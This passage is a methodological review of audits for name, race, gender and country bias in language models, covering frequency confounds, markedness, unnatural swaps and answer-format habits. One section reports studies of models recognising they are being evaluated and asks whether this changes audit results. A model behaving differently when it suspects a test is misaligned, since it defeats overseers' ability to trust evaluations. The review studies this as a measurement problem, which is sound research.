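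Wolfe and Caliskan also put every name into the same 1,000 sentences from Reddit and measured how much the model's internal representation of the name changed between sentences. The representations of rare names changed less than those of common names. The correlation between a name's frequency and the similarity of its representations across sentences ranged from −0.52 to −0.76. They concluded that the models had overfitted rare names, relying too heavily on the few contexts in which those names appeared in the training data.

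The evidence for overfitting is now weaker. Part of it was a correlation between a name's frequency and how far its representation moved from its starting point as it passed through the model. In *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, Wolfe (2022) reported a coding error in the measurement of that movement, and the correlation was no longer significant after the correction. The erratum does not affect the finding that rare names vary less with context.

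There is also little evidence that rarity by itself leads a model to associate a name with unpleasant words. In BERT, the correlation between a minority name's rarity and its closeness to unpleasant words was 0.49 on one word list but −0.02 on a shorter one. In the other three models, it ranged from −0.14 to 0.23.

In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) tried to separate the effect of token length from those of race and gender. They chose 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of race, gender and number of tokens, and inserted them into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. For each name, they recorded how often a version of BERT trained for the task chose wrong answers containing a particular word. For questions about Nichelle, for example, the model chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457. Repeating this for many words gave each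 name a profile of 736 numbers.

An and Rudinger then tested how well a simple classifier could tell two groups of names apart by their profiles, where guessing would be right half the time. It perfectly separated single-token Black women's names from single-token White women's names, so token length cannot explain that difference. It also distinguished Black women's names with one token from those with three, so race and gender cannot explain all the differences either. The results were weaker for GPT-2 and a third model, RoBERTa, perhaps partly because their tokeniser splits names differently. For example, "Nancy" is one token in BERT but two in the others.

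The study did not match names on frequency, so its reported effect of token length could be partly due to the rarity of the names. A difference between profiles also does not show which group the model treats worse.

Other results suggest that rarity has a limited effect on accuracy. Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023), in *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, compared the 200 most common and 200 least common names in American birth records. After BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa were fine-tuned for the task, none was significantly less accurate with rare names, although the consistency of answers across names still differed by 1 to 2 percent between the lists.

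*What's in a Name?* (2020) found no strong link between BERT's accuracy and how often a name appeared in a task's training examples. It suggests that the particular pieces a tokeniser splits a name into may matter. For example, BERT's tokeniser split "Tobey" into "To" and "bey", so the name began with what looked like a preposition.

### Famous namesakes

A count of how often a name appears doesn't show whether most of the mentions refer to one person. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, gave language models text ending in a first name and looked at which word they predicted next. After "A new report from CNN says that Donald", the largest version of GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 99 percent. When the prompt introduced Donald as the writer's best friend, the probability was still 34 percent.

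Shwartz and colleagues also had the model complete sentences such as "Donald is a" 50 times for each name, and scored how negative the completions were. Donald averaged 0.55 and Barack 0.51, compared with 0.33 across all names. The most negative name was Alice, at 0.62, so fame is not the only possible cause.

These associations could also affect answers about other people. Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 short question-and-answer templates about two people and swapped their names. Models trained on one question-answering dataset changed 7 to 16 percent of their answers. Hillary and Donald were among the names that caused the most changes. Models trained on another dataset, which had many examples of names in generic roles, changed at most 2.5 percent.

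An auditor who used Barack as a typical Black name would therefore risk measuring the effect of training text about one president. Pairing it with a White name that appears equally often in the training data would not help if the mentions of that name are spread over thousands of people. If the model readily completes a first name with a celebrity's surname in the next-word test, the auditor can leave that name out.

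### Evidence from newer models

In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had five small open models fill blanks in sentences by choosing between two first names. They measured each name's popularity by the number of American babies given it. Across 300,000 answers, every model favored more popular names, while the number of tokens in a name made no visible difference.

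The preference for popular names may come partly from the question format, because the answer was a name. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that part of the final stage of older models pushes predictions towards words that were common in the training text. A hiring audit that asks for a yes or no answer avoids this problem, since the possible answers are the same whichever name is in the prompt.

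Word frequency can affect how a model reasons about a prompt. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that models were more accurate at judging whether one statement followed from another when the right answer fitted a pattern in how common the words were. The task did not involve attitudes to social groups.

Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether splitting a name into several tokens changes how a model describes someone. They paired single-token names with names of two or three tokens, matching them on race, gender, length and number of voters. Three small models read identical applications and completed the sentence "In one adjective, [name] seems". Partway through the models' computation, adjectives suited to a strong fellowship or job application were more accessible for the single-token names. Most of this effect came from one model, Qwen3-4B.

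The advantage mostly disappeared in the models' answers. Single-token names did significantly worse on the hiring measure, significantly better on the lending measure, and about the same on the fellowship measure. Splitting a name into several tokens can therefore affect a model's internal processing without consistently making its output less favorable to the person.

Names can also affect results when they are only placeholders. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) gave 29 models logic problems about people with names from seven nationality groups, and the same problems with the letters X and Y instead of names. For 23 of the models, accuracy with any group's names was within 4.7 percentage points of accuracy with letters. One model's accuracy varied by about 21 points between nationalities, mostly because it refused to answer 46 percent of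 problems with Indian names and 87 percent with Japanese names. Among the problems it answered, accuracy varied by about 6 points.

### Countries with little coverage

Models can be less accurate about countries that appear less often in their training data. *NaijaFacts* (2026) found that models correctly answered about half of its English questions on the United States and Britain, but their accuracy was 30 percentage points lower on Nigeria. Asking about Nigeria in Yorùbá, one of the country's main languages, reduced accuracy further, to 11.2 percent.

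*NaijaFacts* uses the gap between the United States and Britain to estimate the effect of a country's online prominence. Because that gap was at most one point, the paper concludes that prominence alone has almost no effect, and that Nigeria differs in how much the models have learned about it. But the United States and Britain both have extensive coverage in English, so a small gap between them does not show what happens when coverage is much thinner. Thin coverage is an obvious reason for a model to have learned less about a country.

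A country's prominence can also determine which place a model assumes a question is about. According to *Location Not Found* (2026), models often default to the United States when a question names no country. Among places that share a language, they favour those with more speakers, roughly in line with the logarithm of the population. However, population is only a proxy for the amount of training text about a place, and the two can differ widely.

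### What Kong's controls show

Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, tested whether name swaps leave a pattern that other edits do not. The audit covers ColBERTv2, a model that ranks documents for a search engine. The model scores a document by finding the most similar document token for each query token and adding up the similarities, so an auditor can see how much each query token contributes to a change in the score.

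Kong combined 60 first names into 120 pairs and inserted them into 14 professional profiles, with queries such as "Who is an experienced doctor?" for 33 professions. This gives 55,440 swaps (120 × 14 × 33), which are not independent because they reuse the same names. Swapping names changed the contributions of function tokens such as "who" and "is" 1.44 times as much as those of content words such as "doctor".

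An earlier version of the study attributed this pattern to identity. Kong later found two programming errors. One left out part of the model, and the other replaced "ten" even inside longer words, turning "extensive" into "exfifteensive". After these errors were corrected, control edits that did not swap one person's name for another's produced a similar pattern.

| Edit | Change in function tokens relative to content words | Average change in score |
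|---|---|---|
| One first name for another | 1.39 times | 11.4% |
| Emily for an invented string, such as Zephyrox | 1.59 times | 13.7% |
| "Ten" for another number | 1.61 times | 1.5% |

Names changed the score much more than numbers did, but so did strings that belong to no group, so the pattern is not evidence that the model is responding to race or gender. The controls do not rule out such an effect either, because each used only five pairs of words, and replacing Emily with Zephyrox also removes a recognisable name.

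Kong then tried to predict each name's effect on the function tokens from the other 59 names. Labels for race and gender explained 10.9 percent of the variation, and gender alone explained 14.3 percent. The letter sequences in the names explained 12.8 percent, or 18.6 percent when combined with the race and gender labels. Spelling and social associations are correlated, so the response may have a social cause even though letters predict it.

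The number of pieces in a name explains little of the response, even though the tokeniser split 16 of the 18 Black names and only 8 of the 18 White ones. Across all 60 names, race and gender labels accounted for 35 percent of the variation in function-token scores, and 33 percent after adjusting for the number of pieces. The calculation did not adjust for how often the names appear in text.

### Confounder or pathway?

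Whether an auditor should adjust for frequency depends on the claim. A person's group influences which name they have, and the name can then affect a model's answer by two routes:

- group → name → what the name signals about the group → answer
- group → name → how often the name appears in text → how the model represents it → answer

If the auditor claims that the model responds to what the name Lakisha signals about race, only an effect of that signal supports the claim. The name's frequency in the training data is then a **confounder**, because the choice of name determines both the racial signal and the frequency, and either could have changed the answer. The auditor therefore needs to hold frequency constant.

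Now suppose the claim is that the model treats real people with names like Lakisha worse. Both routes then count, because frequency is one of the ways the harm occurs. An applicant who misses an interview because the model handles her name badly is harmed even if the cause is how often the name appeared in the training data. Holding frequency constant would remove part of the effect the auditor set out to measure.

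An and Rudinger write that even if tokenisation were the main cause of unequal treatment, that would not resolve the concern about fairness, though it might suggest a technical fix. Wolfe and Caliskan go further and describe frequency of representation as one of the variables that inform race and gender in a culture. Sen and Wasow argue that race is a bundle of elements, and if so, rarity could be one of them.

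The two routes are partly connected. A model learns a name's racial associations from the text it appears in, so a very rare name may signal race only weakly. An audit that uses only common names may therefore overstate the response to race that many people with rarer names would encounter.

### Three ways to deal with frequency

An invented example shows what the possible remedies measure. Suppose a hiring model approves applicants at the rates below, and that 80 percent of White applicants but 20 percent of Black applicants have common names.

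| Applicants | Yes, common name | Yes, rare name | Yes, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 66% | 69.2% |
| Black | 68% | 64% | 64.8% |

The overall gap is 4.4 percentage points. At any given name frequency, Black applicants are 2 points behind. The other 2.4 points arise because more Black applicants have rare names, which put an applicant 4 points behind (0.60 × 4 = 2.4).

**Frequency matching** compares common Black names with common White names, and rare Black names with rare White names. It gives the 2-point gap, which is correct if the question is about the racial signal but leaves out more than half of the disadvantage that Black applicants face.

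Matching can also discard most of the names. If an auditor kept only the names in Nayeem and Rafiei's sample that were a single token in all 12 of the tokenisers they studied, the 879 Black women's names would shrink to about 12, while more than 200 White men's names would remain. The few Black women's names left might be unusual in other ways, such as the age or social class associated with them. Matching on frequency alone would keep more names, but it would not ensure that they split into the same number of tokens.

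**Regression adjustment** keeps all the names and estimates the effects together:

yes rate = α + β × group + γ × log(frequency) + error.

Here β is the gap between groups at the same frequency, so it omits the same part of the harm as matching does. It also depends on the assumed relationship between frequency and answers. If almost no Black names are as common as the most common White ones, the regression has to extrapolate. A poor measure of frequency also leaves some confounding in β. Voter rolls and birth records count people instead of mentions, so a count from the model's own training text would be better. Most companies do not publish their training text, but the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models.

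**Within-group swaps** replace a common name with a rare one from the same group, such as Emily with Emilee. In the example, the rare name causes a 4-point drop, which the auditor can use to estimate how much of the overall gap comes from frequency. These swaps do not remove any of the harm, because they leave the original comparison between groups unchanged. A rare spelling may also suggest a different age or class, so even this swap may not isolate the effect of frequency.

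To describe how the model treats actual applicants, the auditor should weight names by how many people in each group have them and report the unadjusted 4.4-point gap. The 2-point gap measures only the effect of the racial signal.

To test whether a model is hostile to Nigeria, an auditor could compare its answers about Nigeria with its answers about countries that appear about as often in the training data. But if the question is whether Nigerians get less accurate information about their own country than Britons do about theirs, that comparison would hide any gap caused by how often each country appears.

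## Unnatural prompts and models that recognise a test

American newspapers wrote about "the first Black president" but rarely called any earlier president a "White president". Replacing "Black president" with "White president" therefore swaps a common phrase for an uncommon one, even though the edit looks symmetrical. Linguists call this asymmetry in usage **markedness**. Writers tend to mention a trait only when it differs from what they expect readers to assume. For example, they write "female CEO" for a woman but just "CEO" for a man.

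The phrase "white president" is unusual in the text that language models learn from, even though both words are common. Counting how often each word appears in the training data would therefore not reveal a problem. Where the phrase does appear, the passage is probably about race. If a model responds differently when an auditor changes the race in the phrase, the difference may reflect an attitude to race or just a reaction to an odd phrase.

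### Sentences labelled White

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, looked for distortions of this kind in sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive, neutral or negative. They filled sentence templates with labels for six groups: African American, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White. The templates came from three datasets:

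- **Amazon** has positive, neutral and negative sentences, such as "It was a splendid show of [race] heritage."
- **NS-Prompts** has descriptions of occupations from Wikipedia, such as what a [race] cartoonist does. All of them are neutral.
- **Regard** has statements about a person of a given race, such as one saying that the person was a pimp, which counts as negative.

They fine-tuned models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families to classify sentiment. To check that the fine-tuning had not caused the results, they also asked six models, including Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, for the sentiment of the Amazon sentences without fine-tuning them for the task. None of the models is newer than 2024 or has more than 13 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to today's leading models.

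The main measure is the false-positive rate for negative sentiment, which is the share of positive or neutral sentences that a model wrongly calls negative. The gap for a group *g* is

gap(g) = FPR(g) − average FPR across the six groups.

On the Amazon sentences, most of the fine-tuned models wrongly classified text labelled White as negative significantly more often than average, and every model wrongly classified it as positive less often than average. The Regard results were similar, but the gaps were smaller. On the occupation sentences, only the RoBERTa and Llama 2 models were more likely to classify text labelled White as negative, though all the models were less likely to classify it as positive.

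The formula makes these gaps harder to interpret because they always add up to zero, so an error that affects one group changes the gaps for all the others. Suppose a model wrongly calls 10 percent of sentences negative for each of five groups and 22 percent for White. The average is 12 percent, which gives White a gap of +10 points and every other group a gap of −2. The model appears to favour the other five, even if only its response to the word "White" is unusual.

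Kohankhaki and colleagues hypothesise that the models make more errors on sentences with an explicit White label because markedness makes these sentences unlike the text the models learned from. They do not think the models are prejudiced against White people. They found a similar pattern for labels such as "heterosexual" and, less consistently, for male labels, which also name a default that writers usually leave unsaid.

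Markedness can't explain all of the results. Several models also had higher negative rates for text labelled African American, even though writers often state that someone is Black. Prejudice in the training data is one possible reason.

The meaning of the sentences may matter too. To many readers, a "splendid show of White heritage" suggests a white-nationalist rally, so negative may be a reasonable label for the sentence. The dataset counts that label as an error because it gives a template the same sentiment whichever group fills the blank. Such associations could help explain why the negative gap for White was close to zero in most model families when the sentences were about cartoonists and other occupations. They do not explain the results for RoBERTa and Llama 2.

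The results for White people also seem to depend on a single adjective. The Amazon set has 300 sentences for White people and 900 for American Indians, which suggests one label for the first group and three for the second. The confidence intervals reflect variation across five runs of each experiment, so they do not show how much the results would change with a different adjective.

The problem may be smaller in newer models. The difference in negative error rates between the highest and lowest groups averaged 20.7 percentage points for Llama 2 13B and 2.0 for Llama 3 8B across the three datasets. But Llama 3 was also more accurate on the Amazon sentences (82 percent compared with 65), and a lower error rate limits how large the difference can be.

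### Separating markedness from a real effect

An auditor can add a version of the prompt with no label, as Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest, and compare "a CEO" with "a White CEO". The difference between the two labelled versions then splits into two parts:

Y(White) − Y(Black) = [Y(White) − Y(no label)] − [Y(Black) − Y(no label)].

In the invented example below, the figures are the percentage of neutral sentences that a model wrongly calls negative.

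| Description | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cartoonist | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A White cartoonist | 18% | 10% | 18% |
| A Black cartoonist | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| **White minus Black** | **+8 points** | **+8 points** | **0 points** |

A paired audit would give the same result for the first two models, but Model 1 is reacting to the White label and Model 2 to the Black one. It would find no difference between the labels in Model 3, although both make errors more common. In that model, prejudice against Black people could be cancelling out an artefact of the word "White".

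*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) gives an example of such a control. The study measures how well simple classifiers detect group labels in a model's internal representations. It places pairs such as "White person" and "Black person" in 340 contexts that vary the profession, trait or activity, and does the same with unlabelled words such as "person" and "individual". The labelled and unlabelled sentences therefore differ systematically only in the label.

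The control is easiest to interpret if the model treats an unlabelled cartoonist as White by default. The word "White" then adds no information about the person's race, so any change must come from mentioning race at all. Hostility towards White people would already have affected the unlabelled sentence. But the model's default is probably a mixture of groups, as Kohankhaki and colleagues point out, and auditors cannot easily determine it without knowing the training data.

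An auditor could also add the label "right-handed", another default that people rarely state. If "a right-handed cartoonist" also gets more negative classifications than "a cartoonist", the model may be reacting to unnecessary detail. The auditor could then put the racial labels where writers normally state everyone's race, such as in a description of a survey sample, to see whether the White gap shrinks. First names could signal race instead, since writers use them for everyone, but names can also suggest class and age, and some are more common than others.

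These tests would still be indirect. Kohankhaki and colleagues think confirming their hypothesis would probably require training a model from scratch on text that states race consistently. They did not attempt this because of the cost.

Markedness could also affect findings that appear to show favouritism towards minorities. The reference person in Tamkin and colleagues' loan and visa scenarios is explicitly white, and changing that label to another race made Llama 3.1 70B more favourable. The model may favour the other groups, or the unusual label "white" may lower the reference person's score. Testing a version of each scenario that omits race would help distinguish these explanations.

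### When one version makes no sense

Some swaps fail to isolate the attribute being tested. Changing "my wife is pregnant" to "my husband is pregnant" changes the spouse's gender but also makes the situation implausible. Replacing "Christian" with "Norwegian" swaps a religion for a nationality, and the two are not alternatives because a person can be both.

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett and colleagues reviewed four widely used bias benchmarks: StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and WinoGender. According to Kohankhaki and colleagues, the review found poor definitions, misalignment and logical failures, and suggested that markedness might also be distorting the scores. It did not measure how much these flaws changed the results.

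Country swaps easily create false statements. Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, but Algeria did not and could not have. If an auditor swaps the countries and asks whether the government's account of its accession is credible, a model can justifiably rate Algeria's account as less credible because the accession never happened. Similarly, a story about a naval blockade is possible for Sweden but not for Mongolia, which has no coast. The model might correct the mistake, treat the prompt as fiction or answer as if the event had happened, and any of these could change its answer without showing an attitude to the country.

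More capable models may be more likely to notice such errors. An auditor could then find a larger gap in a better-informed model and wrongly conclude that it is more biased.

To prevent this, auditors can ask people who do not know the study's purpose to judge whether each version could be true. If either version fails, auditors should drop the pair. Events that could happen to any country tend to be generic, so the remaining pairs may no longer represent the situations the audit was meant to cover. Auditors should therefore report how many pairs they dropped and why.

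### Realism and control

Short templates are easy to control but unlike most of what people write to a chatbot. Their exact wording may also affect the results. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates Is Unreliable* tests this by manually rewriting templates from earlier studies without changing their meaning. It argues against relying on bias scores from a limited set of templates.

Real text is closer to actual use, but a person's group is correlated with their topics, style and circumstances. Real text can also contain much weaker cues to a person's group. The models that Tonneau and colleagues tested identified users as Black far less often from real conversations than from an explicit label.

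*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for studying how a model treats its users. One is to keep the wording of the request identical, except when the cue is the writing style. Another is to use cues that occur naturally, because extreme or implausible ones can distort the bias that users would encounter or make it look smaller.

They accept that natural cues signal several attributes at once. The Chilean name María Quispe, for example, signals both ethnicity and social status. They think an audit should study this combination, and warn that separating the two artificially would make the audit less realistic. Auditors who want to study one attribute should add other kinds of cue, such as an explicit statement of identity, but these statements can trigger safeguards that a name would not.

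Whether explicit labels are a problem depends on the claim the audit is meant to support. If a company's system gives the model each applicant's race, an audit with explicit labels measures what applicants will experience, including the effect of any safeguards. If the system gives the model only names, the same audit could miss discrimination.

### Having a model rewrite the text

Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, tried to get both realistic text and a controlled comparison. They wanted to test whether a toxicity classifier, a program that flags abusive comments, wrongly flags harmless ones because they mention a particular group. They had Google's LaMDA model rewrite real online comments, using instructions such as "make this not about Muslims".

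LaMDA produced up to 16 versions of each comment. Automatic filters removed those that differed too much from the original or still seemed to mention the group. Human raters then judged whether the remaining versions were fluent, avoided mentioning the group, deserved the same toxicity label and kept a similar meaning.

One comment complained that an article never mentioned "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim". Using a word list to delete these terms left three pairs of empty quotation marks. Using a word list to replace them gave "christianity", "christian" and "christian", which is readable but repeats a word. Polyjuice, a program that generates variations of a sentence, changed "Shocking" to "Waving" and "Muslim" to "islandic", so the comment still mentioned Islam and no longer made sense. LaMDA replaced the three terms with "christian", "christians" and "Christ".

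The two word-list methods also put the whole comment in lower case, so an auditor who compared these versions with the originals would also be measuring the effect of removing capital letters.

LaMDA's rewrites are more natural, but they can change much more than the group. In a comment about whether Muslim women have to wear headscarves, LaMDA changed the headscarves to yarmulkes and the Muslim women to Jewish men. The result makes sense, but the edit changes clothing and gender as well as religion. A one-word swap would have changed only the religion and left a puzzling comment about Jewish women and headscarves.

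Other rewrites change the topic. LaMDA turned a sentence about being born transgender into one about being born left-handed, and replaced a Jewish gun-rights group with the National Rifle Association. Fryer and colleagues allowed some changes of topic because they wanted varied comments that might reveal unexpected faults in a classifier. They accepted a version that scored only 2 out of 4 for similarity of meaning if it passed the other checks.

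That standard is too loose for measuring the effect of one attribute. Using a newer model that writes more fluently than LaMDA does not solve this problem, because a coherent rewrite still has to change every detail that depends on religion. An auditor can use such rewrites to find cases worth investigating, then test the details one at a time. In the headscarf example, this would mean changing the clothing and the religion separately, even though some of those versions will sound odd.

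### How often models suspect a test

Prompts that look artificial may also look like a test. Many published bias benchmarks are probably in models' training data, and a model might answer more carefully when it recognises a benchmark.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

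Anthropic used a different measure in its own audits of the same model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a choice it made. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models.

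The 96 and 43 percent figures come from different tests and count different things, so they do not contradict each other. Neither measures how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of this change.

Evidence from a model's internal states can also be misleading. Some researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to those states, to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Since benchmarks tend to have a recognisable layout, a probe may learn the layout instead. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separated the effect of layout from that of being a test, and found that probes responded overwhelmingly to structured benchmark formats and did not generalise to free-form prompts.

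### Does recognising a test change a bias audit?

Gao and Kreiss (2025) come closest to answering this in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*. They gave six open models prompts about people with physical attributes, such as a moustache or long hair, and measured the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". The prompts varied in whether they contained an instruction and whether they mentioned gender. One version begins "The word that immediately comes to mind", and another includes "What gendered pronoun immediately comes to mind".

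To compare two versions, they added up the absolute changes in the three pronouns' probabilities and divided by two:

½ Σ |P₁(pronoun) − P₂(pronoun)|.

If "he" falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and "they" rises from 0.3 to 0.6, while "she" stays at 0.1, the measured change is 0.3. The average was about 0.5 for most models, so rewording the prompt typically moved about half of the probability to different pronouns. Mentioning gender generally had a larger effect than adding an instruction. Models used "they" more and "he" less when the prompt looked more like a bias test.

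Gao and Kreiss also reworked two published gender-bias benchmarks to make gender more prominent. The bias scores changed significantly, and some reversed direction.

These results do not show that the models knew they were being tested. Asking for a "gendered pronoun" changes the question as well as making it look more like a test. Gao and Kreiss say that their findings are compatible with test awareness but do not require it. A model could have learned that "they" is more common in text about gender bias than in other text.

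They also did not swap one person for another. In a paired audit, both prompts may look equally like a test, and a change that affects them equally will cancel out. The auditor needs to know whether recognition changes the difference between the two entities:

[Y(a, test) − Y(b, test)] − [Y(a, ordinary) − Y(b, ordinary)].

Suppose a hiring model in ordinary use accepts applicants named Emily 70 percent of the time and applicants named Lakisha 66 percent of the time. If a test-like prompt raises these rates to 80 and 76 percent, the model's behaviour has changed, but the audit still measures the 4-point gap correctly. If the prompt raises both rates to 80 percent, the audit misses the gap. AISI's 96 percent figure is compatible with either result.

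Recognition could also affect one prompt in a pair more than the other. Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment made Lakisha a famous name in discrimination research, so a model may be more likely to suspect a bias test when it sees Lakisha Washington than Emily Walsh. Gao, Jiang and Yan used both names in their hiring audit, where nine newer models favoured Black names. Test recognition is one possible explanation, but their results do not show whether it played any part.

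An auditor could investigate whether recognising a test changes a model's answers by running the same swaps in two settings. One would use a bare instruction and a yes-or-no question, and the other would put the résumé among the documents and tasks of a normal recruitment system. Using names that do not appear in well-known studies would show whether the names from those studies affect the results. If the gap between names differs across the two settings, recognition could be the reason, but so could the extra text or the different task. To tell these apart, the auditor would need several versions of each setting and some independent evidence of which ones the model recognises as a test.

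The model's written reasoning can provide some of that evidence. However, comparing answers that mention a test with the rest would not measure the effect of recognition, because the prompts that lead to a mention may differ in other ways. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

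## Country swaps: roles, answer format and two conflicting audits

Many audits of country bias describe a dispute between two countries and ask a model which was in the right. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) uses a scenario in which one country's military aircraft enters another's airspace and is shot down, killing the crew. The first country blames a navigation error, and the second says the incursion was deliberate.

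If a model rates France's actions as more justified than China's, it may favour France. It may also favour whichever country was defending its airspace, or whichever answer came first. Two 2026 audits were designed to control for such effects but reached opposite conclusions about where country bias comes from.

### One incident, several apparent preferences

Suppose the two countries are China and France, and write L for the log-odds that the model picks China. A simple way to separate the influences on its answer is

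L = q(c + r × role) + m × mention + p × position + k.

- *q* is +1 if the question asks who acted more justifiably and −1 if it asks who acted less justifiably.
- *c* is the preference for China, which is what the auditor wants to measure.
- *role* is +1 if China defends its airspace and −1 if it sends the aircraft.
- *mention* and *position* are +1 if China comes first in the story and in the list of answers, and −1 if it comes second.
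- *k* is a tendency to answer "China" whatever the question.

The invented model below has no preference between the countries (*c* = 0), but it favours the defender (*r* = 0.8) and the first answer listed (*p* = 0.5). Both *m* and *k* are zero.

| China's role | China's place in the answers | Question | Log-odds of "China" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | First | Who acted more justifiably? | −0.3 |
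| Intruder | Second | Who acted more justifiably? | −1.3 |
| Defender | First | Who acted more justifiably? | +1.3 |
| Defender | Second | Who acted more justifiably? | +0.3 |
| Defender | Second | Who acted less justifiably? | −1.3 |

An auditor who ran only the third version would report odds of almost 4 to 1 in China's favour. The first four versions average zero, which is correct.

Averaging over roles and orders does not remove *k*. To remove it, an auditor must also ask the opposite question. A real preference for China should reverse when the question does, but a habit of answering "China" should not, so half the difference between the two questions' averages is *c*. This assumes that the influences add together. If a model excuses China only when China is the defender, a single average will hide that, so the auditor should also report the results for each role.

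Current models have such habits. For *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies about moral stories from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol. In yes-or-no questions, the models were on average 22 percentage points less likely to endorse a judgement when the question named it ("Was this wrong?") than when the question named its opposite ("Was this right?"). When choosing between two lettered statements, they picked the second about 10 points more often than the first. They also leaned towards the statement containing the word used in the question, a habit that reversing the order of the answers would not remove.

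The opposite question needs careful wording too. After questions such as "Wasn't this wrong?", the model's opening yes or no contradicted the rest of its sentence in 31.3 percent of clear replies, compared with 3.3 percent after plain questions. Asking who acted "less justifiably" avoids this ambiguity.

### Having to choose

If an audit reverses the order of the answers in half its runs, a model that always answers B will choose each country half the time and look perfectly balanced. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found this with a workplace dilemma that Claude Opus 4.8 answered 20 times in each order, choosing B every time. They recommend reporting how often a model keeps the same letter when the order is reversed.

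Even when a model has no position habit, making it choose can reveal or create a preference that doesn't appear when it judges one case at a time. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with existing benchmarks on gender, race and religion. It compared questions about one person, such as whether a school should hire Mary, with questions about two, such as whether the school should hire Mary or James. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama 3.1 70B favoured women by 0.77 when it chose whether a woman or a man should receive some advantage, and by about zero when it considered them separately.

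The gap between the two forms disappeared when the text contained enough information to determine the answer. It was also much smaller when the models answered without reasoning first, falling from 0.77 to 0.24 for Llama.

Allowing a neutral answer can also change the results. An earlier study had models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. Its main findings did not replicate when Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, let the model express indifference. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their preferences, and did so between 48 and 100 percent of the time.

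Marcuzzi and colleagues argue that a neutral option has only a marginal effect on the choices a model still makes, and that it rarely shifts their score by more than 5 points out of 100. Their results for gender are less clear-cut, since the score moved by more than 5 points in 23 of 50 combinations of model and benchmark, and on one benchmark it fell by that much for nine of the ten models. An auditor should report both how often the model stays neutral and which side it favours when it doesn't, because a model that favours France in the 2 percent of cases where it takes a side is very different from one that favours France every time.

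### Swapping who holds a view

An auditor can swap fewer details when a prompt describes a real event. For *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues collected 109 historical events, each with a neutral description and two opposing national viewpoints. They asked four models to choose one viewpoint, call both correct, or call both incorrect. They first left the viewpoints unlabelled, then labelled each with its country, then swapped the labels.

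For the 14 events involving the United States and China, the models responded to the swap mostly by rejecting both views.

| Model | Both incorrect, no labels | Both incorrect, true labels | Both incorrect, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 7.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.5% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.8% | 26.2% | 76.2% |
| GigaChat-Max | 0% | 0% | 14.3% |

Salnikov and colleagues suggest that the swapped names may have confused the models, but rejecting both views may be the right answer. In the dataset's entry on the Greek Civil War, the American viewpoint defends the Truman Doctrine as support for Greek democracy. The swap falsely attributes this view to the Soviet Union. Since the question is which position is "correct", a model with accurate historical information has good reason to reject a misattributed one.

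The unlabelled version can't isolate the effect of the country's name either, because the viewpoints often mention it. GPT-4o-mini chose the American view over the Chinese one 81 percent of the time, but the arguments or their style could be the cause as much as the country. Answer order is a less likely cause, because the model still chose the American view about 80 percent of the time in the pairs with Britain and the Soviet Union, where that view came second.

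An invented border incident avoids false history, because either country could have sent the aircraft.

### The case that post-training creates country bias

In pretraining, developers train a base model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. They then turn it into a chatbot through post-training, which uses example answers and feedback. Bladon and Bent argue that country bias comes from post-training, although researchers have often assumed that a model's biases come from the pretraining documents.

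The researchers compared the base and chat versions of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three from Western companies and four from Chinese developers. They wrote 79 scenarios, filled them with the 28 possible pairs of eight countries, and translated them into French and Chinese. They asked both which country acted more justifiably and which acted less justifiably. For each prompt, they measured the probabilities that each model gave to answers A and B, and averaged them over both orders of the countries.

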